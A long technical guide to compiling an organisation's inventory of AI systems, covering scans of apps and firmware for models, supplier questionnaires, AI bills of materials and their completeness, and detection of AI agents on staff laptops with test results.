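An inference library is the code that loads a model and runs it. An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that models use. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of AI on phones, that the inference library assigns calculations to the ordinary processor, the graphics processor or the accelerator. The app's own code may therefore never mention the accelerator, so the analyst should also look for calls to it in the inference library.

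No single clue is reliable, so scanners combine several. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched the libraries in Android apps for the names of AI frameworks, then looked for files with a typical model extension or in a folder such as `models`. It kept a file only if it was larger than 8 KB, did not have an unlikely extension such as `.jpg`, and came from an app with an AI library. Searching by file extension alone would have missed many models. In a manual check of 100 AI apps, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common extension was the uninformative `.bin`.

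The scanner should also compute a *hash* of each model, a short code derived from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so an analyst who identifies a model once can recognise copies of it elsewhere. For example, Sun and colleagues found one model in 81 different apps. It performs liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera.

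### What large scans have found

Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found AI models in 1,468 of them, or 3.1%. That share is now only of historical interest, but they also measured recall, which few later studies have done. They ran their scanner on 219 apps known to contain AI and 219 known not to. It flagged none of the apps without AI but missed 30 that contained it, all of which used frameworks that were not on its keyword list, so recall was 86%. The paper gives the share of misses as 6.8%, but it wrongly divides the 30 by all 438 apps. Dividing by the 219 apps that contain AI gives 13.7%.

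Later studies have extracted many more models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes one that obtained 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) reports a much lower yield. Of 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, 674 contained packages for TensorFlow Lite, and the researchers extracted 244 models from them. They looked only for models in this format, so the result is a poor guide to how many of the apps used AI.

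Searching for model files also misses most of the evidence. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, built a scanner that extracts the names of packages, functions and web addresses from an app and asks a language model which of them relate to AI. They compared it with an older scanner that uses fixed rules, on 3,819 Android apps from 2019 to 2023:

| Result | Apps |
|---|---:|
| Both scanners found AI | 546 |
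| Only the language model found AI | 820 |
| Only the fixed rules found AI | 9 |
| Neither found AI | 2,444 |

Liu and colleagues checked 86 of the 820 by hand and confirmed AI in 83. If that share holds for the rest, the fixed rules found about 41% of the apps with AI, or less if both scanners missed some. The rules missed apps partly because they did not recognise certain calls to OpenAI's service, which some developers put in the app's compiled libraries. Of the 11,081 AI components that the new scanner identified, only 644, or 6%, were model files. The new scanner found 1,366 AI apps and the fixed rules found 603, so it found 127% more, not the 242% that the abstract claims.

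The scanner's recall of 91% also needs careful interpretation, because people labelled only components that the software had already extracted from the apps. Anything it failed to extract does not count as a miss. All 3,819 apps were chosen because their store descriptions suggested AI, yet the scanner found AI in only 36% of them. Some developers may have exaggerated their use of AI. Others may send the user's data to their own server and run the model there, in which case the app contains only an ordinary web address. Developers also scramble the names in their code to make it harder to copy, and a language model can't interpret a function with a name like `d.f.e.x.b`.

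The method is practical for checking the apps on employees' phones. Liu and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per app with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. At that speed, checking 200 apps would take about a day and a half.

### When there is no model file to find

Some developers encrypt their models so that competitors can't copy them. Encrypted data looks random, and a scanner can detect this by measuring a file's *entropy*, a score from 0 to 8 for how unpredictable its bytes are. In the app store for which Sun and colleagues plotted these scores, unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored close to 8. Compressed files also score high, so the scanner has to exclude them by file type. It can then report that a file is probably an encrypted model, but not what the model does. Such results are common, since 59% of the apps with models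 in that study had encrypted them.

An analyst can read an encrypted model by running the app on a phone with the usual restrictions removed and copying the model from memory after the app decrypts it. Sun and colleagues extracted models this way from 66% of the apps that encrypted them. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier method of this kind failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Developers can write their own decryption functions, so nobody has a complete list of the functions to watch. An inventory rarely justifies this much effort, so the analyst can instead record an encrypted model's purpose as unknown and ask the supplier about it.

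Compiling a model causes a different problem, because tools such as TVM turn it into machine code within the program, leaving no separate file with a recognisable format. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* explains that TVM also merges the model's layers and disguises its operations. Researchers have built decompilers to reverse the process, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), but an analyst has to suspect that a program contains a model before trying a decompiler on it.

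An app may also download its model after the scan. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that had an AI library but no model, and concluded that they must download one later. Scanning the phone again after installation will catch some of these models, but not all, because an app can load a model straight into memory each time it needs it, without saving a copy. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) points this out in its analysis of an AI component of Android.

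Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found that Apple delivers models in three ways: some come with the operating system, some are downloaded by devices on demand, and some are distributed through a system for testing different variants. Only the first kind has to wait for an operating system update, so two iPhones with the same version of iOS can have different models. A scan of the firmware Apple publishes will therefore miss some of the models on a phone in use.

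In the same study, Agyemang and colleagues counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. Of these, 32 were for voice services, 27 for ranking search results, 22 for managing power and six for filtering text messages. The study also gives a count of 463 items for the same device, which includes loose data files and duplicates. The number may also differ on a phone that somebody has used for a year.

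Most of these models were easy to find, though hard to examine. The researchers tried to convert 855 compiled models from the test device and Apple's firmware into a form that standard tools can load, and succeeded with 155. An inventory does not need the conversion, because the file name and surrounding folder often indicate a model's purpose. Descriptive data inside the model can help, but on a Mac that the team also searched, their software could read descriptions in only 209 of 361 compiled models.

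A company that issues iPhones needs only one collective inventory entry for the phone's built-in AI, rather than 320 entries, and can cite the iOS version as evidence. The same applies to the models that focus a camera or clean up the sound in a headset. But if a shop's cameras contain a model that estimates customers' ages, that use needs its own entry, and the firmware scan may be the first sign that the feature exists.

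### Equipment that is unsafe to scan

Searching a copy of the firmware on a separate computer avoids the risk of disrupting the device by scanning it directly. Old industrial controllers can stop responding when they receive network traffic they don't expect, and a hospital can't install a scanner on a ventilator while a patient depends on it. The supplier's contract may also forbid the customer to install software or take the firmware apart, and breaking that rule can end the warranty or the maintenance service.

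These machines are among the most important to include. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes such as power generation and water treatment. The risks listed in the guidance include models of an industrial process that drift over time and AI that leads to safety procedures being bypassed. An operator can't check a model for drift without knowing which machine contains it.

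The operator can start with manuals, maintenance records and the options listed on the purchase order. If the maker provides the firmware and the contract allows it, an analyst can unpack a copy. A spare machine disconnected from the plant is safer to test than one in service. The team can also examine a copy of the network traffic without sending anything to the machines. This may reveal a connection to the maker's cloud service, where a model could be running, but not a model that runs entirely inside the machine.

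Hospitals can also compare their equipment registers with a list of AI-enabled devices published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. The list gives each device's name, maker and submission number. A device's name is often written differently in the register, so it is better to ask the maker for the submission number and match on that.

A match shows that the FDA has authorised an AI-enabled version of the product, but the hospital may own an older version or may not have bought the AI option. The register therefore needs the software version as well as the machine's model. A device without a match may still contain AI, because the FDA does not present its list as complete. The list also excludes devices sold only outside the United States and software that is not a medical device, such as a program that predicts which patients will miss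 their appointments.

### Asking the supplier

Customers can't inspect the software behind an online service because it runs on the supplier's systems. Installed software often contains inherited models, as Wiz's scans showed, but the licence may prohibit taking the product apart. When buyers can't inspect a product themselves, there are several ways to find out from the supplier what AI it contains.

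Release notes are the easiest place to start. They are free and dated, and they cover features that the supplier added after the sale. However, suppliers write them partly as advertising, so they will probably headline a new writing assistant but may describe a change to the model that scores transactions for fraud as "performance improvements" or leave it out.

A questionnaire to the supplier can cover features that the release notes leave out. As with staff, it is better to ask which features produce a score, ranking, prediction, text or image than to ask "Do you use AI?" Further questions can cover which model and version each feature uses, who runs the model, what customer data it receives and whether the customer can turn the feature off. The supplier's sales staff may not know the answers, so the inventory should record who replied and when. The IRS might have learned about ID.me's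 models years earlier if it had asked how ID.me compares a taxpayer's face with an identity document.

A customer can check some of a supplier's questionnaire answers. If the supplier offers a mobile app, an analyst may be able to scan it for AI. Under EU data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another company. Many suppliers therefore publish a list of these companies, called subprocessors. If the list includes OpenAI or Anthropic but the supplier answered that the product contains no AI, the customer has a good reason to ask again.

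A questionnaire's answers can go out of date, so the buyer needs a contract term that requires the supplier to give notice before it adds an AI feature or changes the model behind one. A large customer can insist on this in a new contract, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and older contracts may not change until renewal. The buyer can also ask for an AI-BOM with every release.

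### What an AI-BOM contains

A bill of materials is a parts list. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the idea to engineering drawings for weapons in the First World War. The two main formats for software are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX appeared in 2011 to record the licences of software packages. The OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help find vulnerable components. CycloneDX has had fields for AI models and datasets since June 2023.

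SPDX followed with version 3.0 in April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, describe 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory, because the group wanted a form short enough that people would fill it in.

This invented CycloneDX document describes a small model that scores CVs:

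```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7c1d2f0e-5b7a-4c39-9a41-0d6e8f3b2a15",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "cv-match-small",
    "version": "2.1",
    "supplier": {"name": "Example Ltd"},
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-classification",
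        "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "Job applications 2019-2023"}]
      },
      "considerations": {
        "useCases": ["Score how well a CV fits a job advert"],
        "technicalLimitations": ["Tested only on CVs in English"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The first four lines identify the document, and the first `version` is the document's own. The model's version, 2.1, is further down. Software that reads the wrong one will record every model as version 1. SPDX has places for the same facts under other names:

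| Fact | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | `version`, inside the component | `packageVersion` |
| Supplier | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` |
| Intended use | `useCases` | `informationAboutApplication` |
| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation` |
| Training data | `datasets` | A linked dataset record |

An AI-BOM can fill in several technical fields of an inventory entry, but it contains the supplier's intended use, so the customer still has to record its own. SPDX 3.0 also lacks fields for how the model is configured and deployed, so the customer has to find out separately where the model runs and with what settings. Rajbahadur and colleagues left those fields for version 3.1.

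The SPDX format suits some legal duties. Rajbahadur and colleagues identified 14 kinds of information in the EU AI Act's rules on registering high-risk systems and testing them in real conditions. They found that SPDX could record all of them except which parties took part in testing. This finding doesn't show whether suppliers actually fill in the information.

### How complete the documents are

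In July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman reported the largest study of completeness, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator automatically reads a model's public page and files, writes a CycloneDX document and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no document scored above 68.7.

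Even 54 is generous. Every document gets 20 points for having the four lines that identify the document, which the generator writes itself. Information about the model is much less complete:

| Information | Share of documents that have it |
|---|---:|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to the source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
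| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every document had something in the description field, but in all except 211 it was only placeholder text. A buyer who only checks whether fields are empty would have counted the placeholders as complete descriptions.

The zero for intended use is suspicious because publishers on Hugging Face often explain what their models are for, and it is unlikely that none did so for almost 98,000 models. The generator probably does not look for this information or puts it somewhere else, since it filled in a "primary purpose" field for nearly every model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. The zeros, including those for ethical considerations and performance measures, are therefore better evidence of what the generator records than of what publishers disclose.

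The intermediate figures probably reflect publishers' habits more closely. Among models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% also listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither. A company choosing between two similar open models could reasonably prefer the one with a paper, if only because the company will have less to find out for itself. The sample is less useful for judging the models inside phones and machines, because 84% of its models generate text.

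A trial at a large multinational software company had a similar result from the buyer's side. Between June and September 2024, a team there tested how much of an SPDX document it could fill in automatically for other suppliers' models by reading web pages and querying services such as Hugging Face. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that software could fill 40% of the fields, but they don't report how many of those answers were correct. Somebody would have to research the other 60% or ask the supplier.

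Suppliers can do better because they have the training records. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that works with MLflow, a program developers use to record how they train models. The generator copies facts such as settings and test results directly from those records. To write descriptions, it gives the code and documentation to a language model on the developer's own machines, so private code does not leave the company.

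Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to them. AIGen produced 124 fields, of which they rated 59% perfect and 32% good, with only minor details missing. The fields copied from training records were consistently perfect. The written descriptions sometimes contained invented facts or missed information in long files. The model's limitations were often not stated in any source available to AIGen.

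The 91% total measures the quality of only the fields that AIGen filled in, not the ones it left empty, so it can't be compared with the 54.3 for Hugging Face. The team also graded its own tool, on projects it had prepared for the test. Still, the results suggest it would be sensible for software to copy the recorded facts and for developers to write or check the rest. Developers may not find the time, though. An engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritize documentation".

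### A complete document for the wrong model

An AI-BOM can have every field filled in and still describe a model that the customer isn't using. If Example Ltd replaced version 2.1 of its CV model with 2.2 but sent out the old document again, the completeness score would not change. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) points out that SPDX and CycloneDX describe a system's parts at one moment and do not check what is running. Neither format ties the description to the model in a way that would expose a later change.

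Model names do not reliably identify models either. Agyemang and colleagues found that one Apple model was at version 9.0.0 on some devices and 9.2.0 on Apple TV. Another model's name was also used on Apple TV, but for a different model with a single input. An inventory that matched models by name would have merged them.

Fingerprints are more reliable. Both formats can include one, and a customer with access to the model file can compute its fingerprint and compare the two. The supplier should provide a fingerprint of the file that contains the weights, not just of the whole package. Three of Apple's models had identical weights across devices and differed only in an internal build label, so comparing whole packages would have flagged them as changed. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the supplier documented, but the supplier's description of it may still be inaccurate,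 and the program may load a different file.

Safronov and colleagues propose a stricter system, in which developers digitally sign the training data, code, settings and weights, and software checks the running system against the signatures. This would detect a substituted model if the supplier adopted the system and the customer could run the check. It would not show that the model is safe or that the original description was true.

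None of this helps the customer of an online service, who never receives the model file. The supplier may also be calling another company's model under a name that always points to the latest version, so it may not know exactly when the model changed. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, an AI-BOM for the June version may describe a different model from the one that assessed the application. A buyer can ask the supplier to store the model's identifier with each result and to keep a dated history of the versions it has used.

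## Finding agents on staff computers and in network traffic

An agent on an employee's laptop can use a model without touching the company's cloud accounts or its code. Suppose a marketing manager installs the Claude desktop app, pays for it personally and asks it to sort a folder of customer complaints. The requests go straight from the laptop to Anthropic, so they don't appear in the company's cloud logs or on its cloud bill. The agent edits files on the laptop, and none of its work is saved in a code repository. Coding agents are easier to trace, but a code scan finds them only if developers save the agents' work or settings where the scanner can read them.

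The company therefore has to examine the laptop itself or its network traffic. Security companies call staff computers "endpoints", a different use of the word from the endpoint where a model answers requests. Canale and Soulis built and tested a detector for agents on Windows laptops. As of November 2026, they knew of no earlier academic study that had compared methods for detecting such agents on the same test.

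### Proxies, inventories and event logs

Many companies send staff web traffic through a proxy, a server that checks and logs each connection. Software then matches the logs against a catalogue of known services. The catalogue in Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps has more than 31,000 applications, with categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers. The product can't discover applications missing from the catalogue. This method suits chatbots, which employees mostly use in a browser.

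Proxy logs are less useful for agents. They may show that a laptop contacted OpenAI, but not which program did so, and an approved application looks the same as an employee's own script. The proxy can log a laptop's traffic outside the office only if the laptop has the proxy's client software. A model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic. Encryption is also reducing what the logs contain. Encrypted Client Hello, an internet standard published in March 2026, hides the name of the site a program is contacting, although address lookups can still reveal it.

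Researchers can infer some of the content of encrypted traffic, and which agent produced it, from the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite one study that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses and worked out the topic of 53%. Another identified which agent had produced the traffic, with an F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.866. For an inventory, this method takes a lot of work and yields little. Somebody has to capture the traffic and train models to recognise each agent and provider, and the result is a probability that is not tied to a particular program or user. The method also comes close to reading what employees write, which an inventory does not need.

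A software inventory is much simpler. Security products compile one from the Windows registry and the disk, and refresh it every few hours. It misses home-made scripts and does not show whether anyone uses the products it lists.

Continuous telemetry records events as they happen. For example, Microsoft's Sysmon can log every program that starts, every network connection and every address lookup. An analyst can search these logs for a program that looked up a model provider's address and later started a *shell*, a program that runs text commands. Telemetry can detect an agent that runs for only a few seconds, but it produces a lot of data and does not show what is installed or how it is configured.

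Canale and Soulis rate these methods as follows, based on their design and not on measured performance:

| Method | Known products | Home-made agents | Models on the laptop | Laptops away from the office | Which user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web proxy | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Encrypted traffic analysis | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Software inventory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
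| Continuous telemetry | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's agent discovery | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### What Microsoft's discovery covers

Microsoft has rapidly expanded its discovery of local agents, so descriptions from the spring are out of date. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would start with one agent, OpenClaw, on Windows. By June, it was advertising more than 20. Microsoft's *Now generally available*, a post of 29 October, puts the current total at more than 50 "supported agents and MCP servers" on Windows and macOS, without a separate figure for agents. The list includes Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the ChatGPT desktop app. Other security companies sell similar products. According to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), Bitdefender's lists AI assistants, MCP servers and programs for running models on Windows machines.

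Agent discovery runs only on machines that report to Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, and it requires a Plan 2 licence or higher. Microsoft's instructions for the preview version also required Defender Antivirus to be in active mode and excluded national clouds, so a company with another antivirus product should check whether its machines qualify. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Microsoft's notices, lists discovery inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, as still in preview. Defender has supported Linux desktops since December, but the notice about agent discovery mentions only Windows and macOS.

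Defender finds an agent by observing its activity, so it may miss one that somebody has installed but never opened. For each agent it finds, it records the version, the supplier, the user account and any MCP servers in the settings. These details can go into an inventory's asset fields, but the user still has to supply the agent's purpose.

Microsoft Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows one entry, and if the same developer also uses it on a desktop computer, Defender shows two. A company with 300 entries may therefore have far fewer than 300 people using agents. A single entry may also cover several use cases, since one of those 15 folders could contain job applications and the other 14 a website.

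The "Shadow AI" page in the Microsoft 365 admin center can show a different total from Defender's. According to Microsoft's preview guidance, the page covers only Windows devices enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company machines, so Macs that appear in Defender would be missing.

Both screens depend on a list of products. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about discovering an agent that is not a product, such as a short Python script written by an analyst. They designed their own detector partly to fill this gap.

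### The traces an agent leaves

Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that reaches a language model online or on the same machine, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings.

A scanner can't easily observe the loop, so the detector looks for a process (a running program) that contacts a model and has started a shell, directly or through another program. This test misses agents that edit files or make web requests without starting a shell, so the detector needs other evidence to find them.

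The paper sorts agents and related software into nine classes, from command-line coding agents and desktop apps to home-made scripts and MCP servers. The classes overlap. Claude Code is a command-line coding agent, but it can also run as a code editor extension and start its own MCP servers. A team that added up the counts for each class could count one agent three times, so the detector reports one finding per tool and user.

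Six layers of evidence can reveal an agent. Canale and Soulis compared what Claude Code and a short Python agent left in each layer on the same workstation:

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | File name, location, publisher's signature | `claude.exe`, in its usual folder | Nothing specific, only `python.exe` |
| Runtime structure | Programs it starts, code libraries it loads | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
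| Network | Connections, and the services at the other end | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions, packages | An extension, a package and a launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP servers, names of API keys | Settings folders | Nothing |
| History | Records of past use | Date of last activity | Nothing |

A software inventory relies on the first and fourth layers, which contain nothing useful about the Python agent. The only evidence of that agent is its behaviour while running, so a scan at the wrong moment misses it.

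Commercial agents are easier to find because their settings remain on the disk between sessions. The settings files can list the MCP servers an agent is set up to use, which helps the inventory's owner judge what the agent could do. An agent with access to a payroll database deserves more attention than one that can only search documentation. The detector reads settings in the user's own folders but not those inside individual projects.

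### The behavioural twin

Security software has long detected unknown viruses by their behaviour. The same approach could help find agents, but developers' ordinary tools behave in similar ways. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. When a developer types `npm install` to add a package to a JavaScript project, the computer also downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run the package's installation commands in a shell.

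Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into behaviour, β(*p*), and identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes the kinds of process the program starts and the number, length and timing of its connections. Identity means names, such as those of the software, its publisher and the service it contacts.

1. Take an agent *a* that contacts a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell.
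2. Replace the model's address with that of PyPI, a public index of Python packages, and change nothing else. The new program *b* is an ordinary automation script.
3. The two programs are *behavioural twins*: β(*a*) = β(*b*), but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).
4. A detector *f* that uses only behaviour has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer: *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*).
5. If the detector flags both programs, the script is a false positive. If it flags neither, it has missed the agent.

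Canale and Soulis call the argument trivial, and nobody could dispute it for exact twins. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being an agent's twin. Real agents behave in ways that simple rules don't check. For example, a model usually sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and the agent may run its next command just after the stream ends. A detector that measured such timing might separate most real agents from most real scripts. The paper leaves this to future work, so it shows only that simple behavioural rules are inadequate.

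Even a perfect behavioural detector would not show whether the organisation has approved a tool, which is the main question for governance. Approval depends on which tool it is, and approved and unapproved coding agents may behave identically.

### Adding the identity of the service

A connection to OpenAI shows that a program is contacting a model, but it doesn't show that the program is an agent, because chat programs make the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore combine this evidence with evidence of what the program does. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, first checks whether a process is connected to a known model service and then whether it has started a shell. The first check distinguishes an agent from a program that also starts a shell but doesn't contact a model.

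Agent Detector recognises the services from a catalogue of 184 addresses and address ranges, and it also has descriptions of 39 tools. Windows, like traffic logs, lists connections only by numerical address, so the detector has to work out which service each address belongs to. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, so a connection to that range is good evidence by itself. OpenAI, Mistral and some others use content-delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses. For these, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up. This match is weaker evidence, so the detector reports an agent only if it also finds a shell.

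Agent Detector ignores connections from web browsers because a proxy can already log them. A company that ran only this detector would miss all employee use of ChatGPT in a browser, which may be most of the company's AI use.

Each finding has a confidence rating and one of four levels: active, recent, installed or residue (files left behind by a removed tool). The levels are useful for an inventory, but a tool marked active may not be in use. On the test machine, the detector marked two background services as active, one from Claude Desktop and one from Codex, but Windows runs both whether or not anyone is using the apps. An earlier version of the catalogue also wrongly reported leftovers from GitHub's command-line agent on a machine that did not have it, because the Copilot software in a code editor had started to use the same folder.

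Scans are fast enough to repeat often. The median scan took 154 milliseconds, and hourly scans would use less than ten seconds of processor time a day. The detector does not read prompts or files. It shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy but does not block anything.

### The test

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one Windows 11 laptop, the first author's own development machine. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. Most of these connected to a real model service every five seconds and passed a harmless command to a shell. The service refused each request because the key was invalid. One agent used a simulated model on the laptop, one controlled a browser instead of a shell, and one connected only intermittently.

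The test also included three AI components that were not agents: a program that loads the software for running a model, an MCP server by itself, and a script that calls a model but has no tools. The nine benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five routine developer tasks such as `npm install`, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but did not use AI.

The researchers compared Agent Detector with three simple detectors. The first looked for the file names of known products. The second was a behavioural rule that flagged any Python, Node.js or similar process with an encrypted connection and a shell. The third applied the same rule to every process. During each trial, which lasted about half a minute, Agent Detector scanned three times, while the simple detectors checked about once a second. Canale and Soulis ran the whole test five times and counted an agent as found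 if a detector caught it in most of the runs:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Behaviour, selected processes | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Behaviour, any process | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
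| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Searching for product names found none of the synthetic agents, which was inevitable because none of them was a product. The same method did find real AI tools on the laptop, so this result is not a reason to avoid keeping a software inventory.

Both behavioural rules flagged `npm install` and all three twins, which the researchers had built to defeat such rules. The precision figures of 0.69 and 0.71 depend largely on the number of twins in the test, so they don't predict how many false alarms a company would get. Without the twins, the two rules would have scored 0.90 and 0.91. With six twins instead of three, the first would have fallen to 0.56. Better evidence comes from outside the trials, where the broader rule also flagged the code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays folders. A company that applied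 this rule to its developers' laptops could expect false alarms on most of them.

Precision and recall here cover only agents, but an AI inventory should also include the three components. Agent Detector found all three, while the behavioural rules found only the MCP server. In total, Agent Detector found all 15 pieces of AI software, and the two rules found 10 and 11.

The paper also compares Agent Detector's findings on the laptop's real software with those of a separate inventory script. The two agreed on all nine items, including three active tools, three leftovers and one tool that was absent. The script reads the same kinds of records as the detector, so both could miss the same tool.

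### Why the perfect score is too generous

Finding all 12 agents is only limited evidence of high recall. A detector with a true recall of 0.735 would still have a 2.5% chance of finding all 12, because 0.735¹² is about 0.025. This is how the researchers get the lower limit of 0.74. The detector's interval overlaps with those of both behavioural rules, so the test is too small to rank the detectors. The calculation also treats the 12 agents as a random sample of the agents in use, but the researchers wrote them to cover different classes.

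Canale and Soulis give three reasons why the perfect score overstates their detector's performance. One is that it found two of the agents in only three of five runs. Across all five runs, it made 56 of 60 possible detections, or 93%. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed the intermittent agent in every run, and recall fell to 0.92.

They also corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes in this test. The first version flagged the script with the inherited setting as an agent, and the next missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks. Fixing these faults was sensible, but those five cases no longer show how the detector would perform on new cases. Without them, the detector found all eight agents and flagged none of the eight benign workloads, but the lower limit of the interval drops to 0.63.

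Scan timing matters most for everyday use. In the test, Agent Detector scanned within seconds of each agent starting, while the DNS cache still held the provider's name. In normal use it scans once an hour. In a separate experiment, agents stayed connected to four providers for six minutes. The detector could identify the connection in 168 of 288 scans, and in none after the first five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore often come too late for these providers. Identifying a provider by its reserved address range avoids this problem, but only works if the provider publishes one.

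In another experiment, the researchers measured the intermittent agent more carefully by running it for about seven minutes and scanning 40 times at random intervals. The agent was connected to its model during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%). The detector also found a shell in only four scans, and so labelled the program a probable agent in those four.

For an inventory, a 38% chance of detection per scan may be enough, because the agent has to be found only once. If the agent worked all day and each of eight hourly scans had an independent 38% chance, at least one scan would detect it about 98% of the time. If the employee used it for only one hour each month, the chance in any month would be nearer 38%. The calculation assumes a provider with a reserved address range. Canale and Soulis have not yet measured how much of the time real agents are connected,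 which may be more or less than for this synthetic one.

The test also used a generous definition of success, counting an agent as found even if the detector reported only that a process was contacting a model, with no evidence that it took actions. Only 10 of the 12 agents met the stricter rule of a model connection plus a shell. Under that rule, recall would be 0.83, the same as for the broader behavioural rule. Agent Detector's advantage in this test is that it reached that level without flagging any benign workload. The looser definition is reasonable for an AI inventory, since a program that contacts a model belongs on the list whether or not it is an agent.

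### What laptop scans do not cover

Agent Detector is meant to find agents that employees use openly and in good faith, and Canale and Soulis do not expect it to catch someone determined to avoid it. It can also miss agents that run only briefly or use a model service missing from its catalogue. It does not cover programs in virtual machines or containers on the laptop, or agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits and tests code on remote machines, so a repository scan is more likely to find it. The detector works only on Windows, although macOS and Linux keep similar evidence.

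A catalogue of agents goes out of date quickly. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed theirs, so only the general rules can find it until they add it to the catalogue. Anyone comparing two scans should record which version of the catalogue each one used. Without that record, they can't tell whether a rise from 40 agents to 70 means that staff have started using more agents or that the newer catalogue includes more of them.

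No published test shows how many of the agents on a company's laptops any of these methods would find. Canale and Soulis propose a pilot of a few weeks in which the detector would run on staff machines, show no notices and report only totals. This would give a better idea of false positives and of how many agents are home-made, but measuring recall would still require another way to find the agents the detector missed.

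A company can measure its coverage of laptops by comparing its list of laptops with those that report to the scanner. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so the team can tell a laptop with no agents from one that has stopped reporting. Employees' own computers are not on the company's list, and the company may have no right to scan them. If staff use their own computers for work, the company has to ask them which AI tools they run there.

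## Combining detections and measuring what is missing

Scans of cloud accounts, code and devices each produce a list of assets, and one system can appear on several lists. To count the organisation's AI use cases, a team has to work out which detections belong to the same use case, then estimate how many use cases no scan detected.

### From detections to use cases

Suppose a company's scanners report five findings:

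| Finding | Source | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code that calls a model | Code scan | Repository `hr/cv-ranker`, commit `a41f` |
| 2. Container image with an AI library | Image scan | Image hash `9c2e`, built from commit `a41f` |
| 3. Calls to a model on Bedrock | Cloud log | Service identity `cv-ranking-service` |
| 4. Stored API key for Bedrock | Cloud scan | Key that belongs to `cv-ranking-service` |
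| 5. Calls to a model on Azure OpenAI | Cloud log | Service identity `ai-gateway` |

Findings 1 to 4 all concern one tool that ranks job applicants. The build record connects the commit to the image, the deployment record shows that the image runs as `cv-ranking-service`, and the key belongs to the same identity. A team that makes an entry for each finding will count this use case four times.

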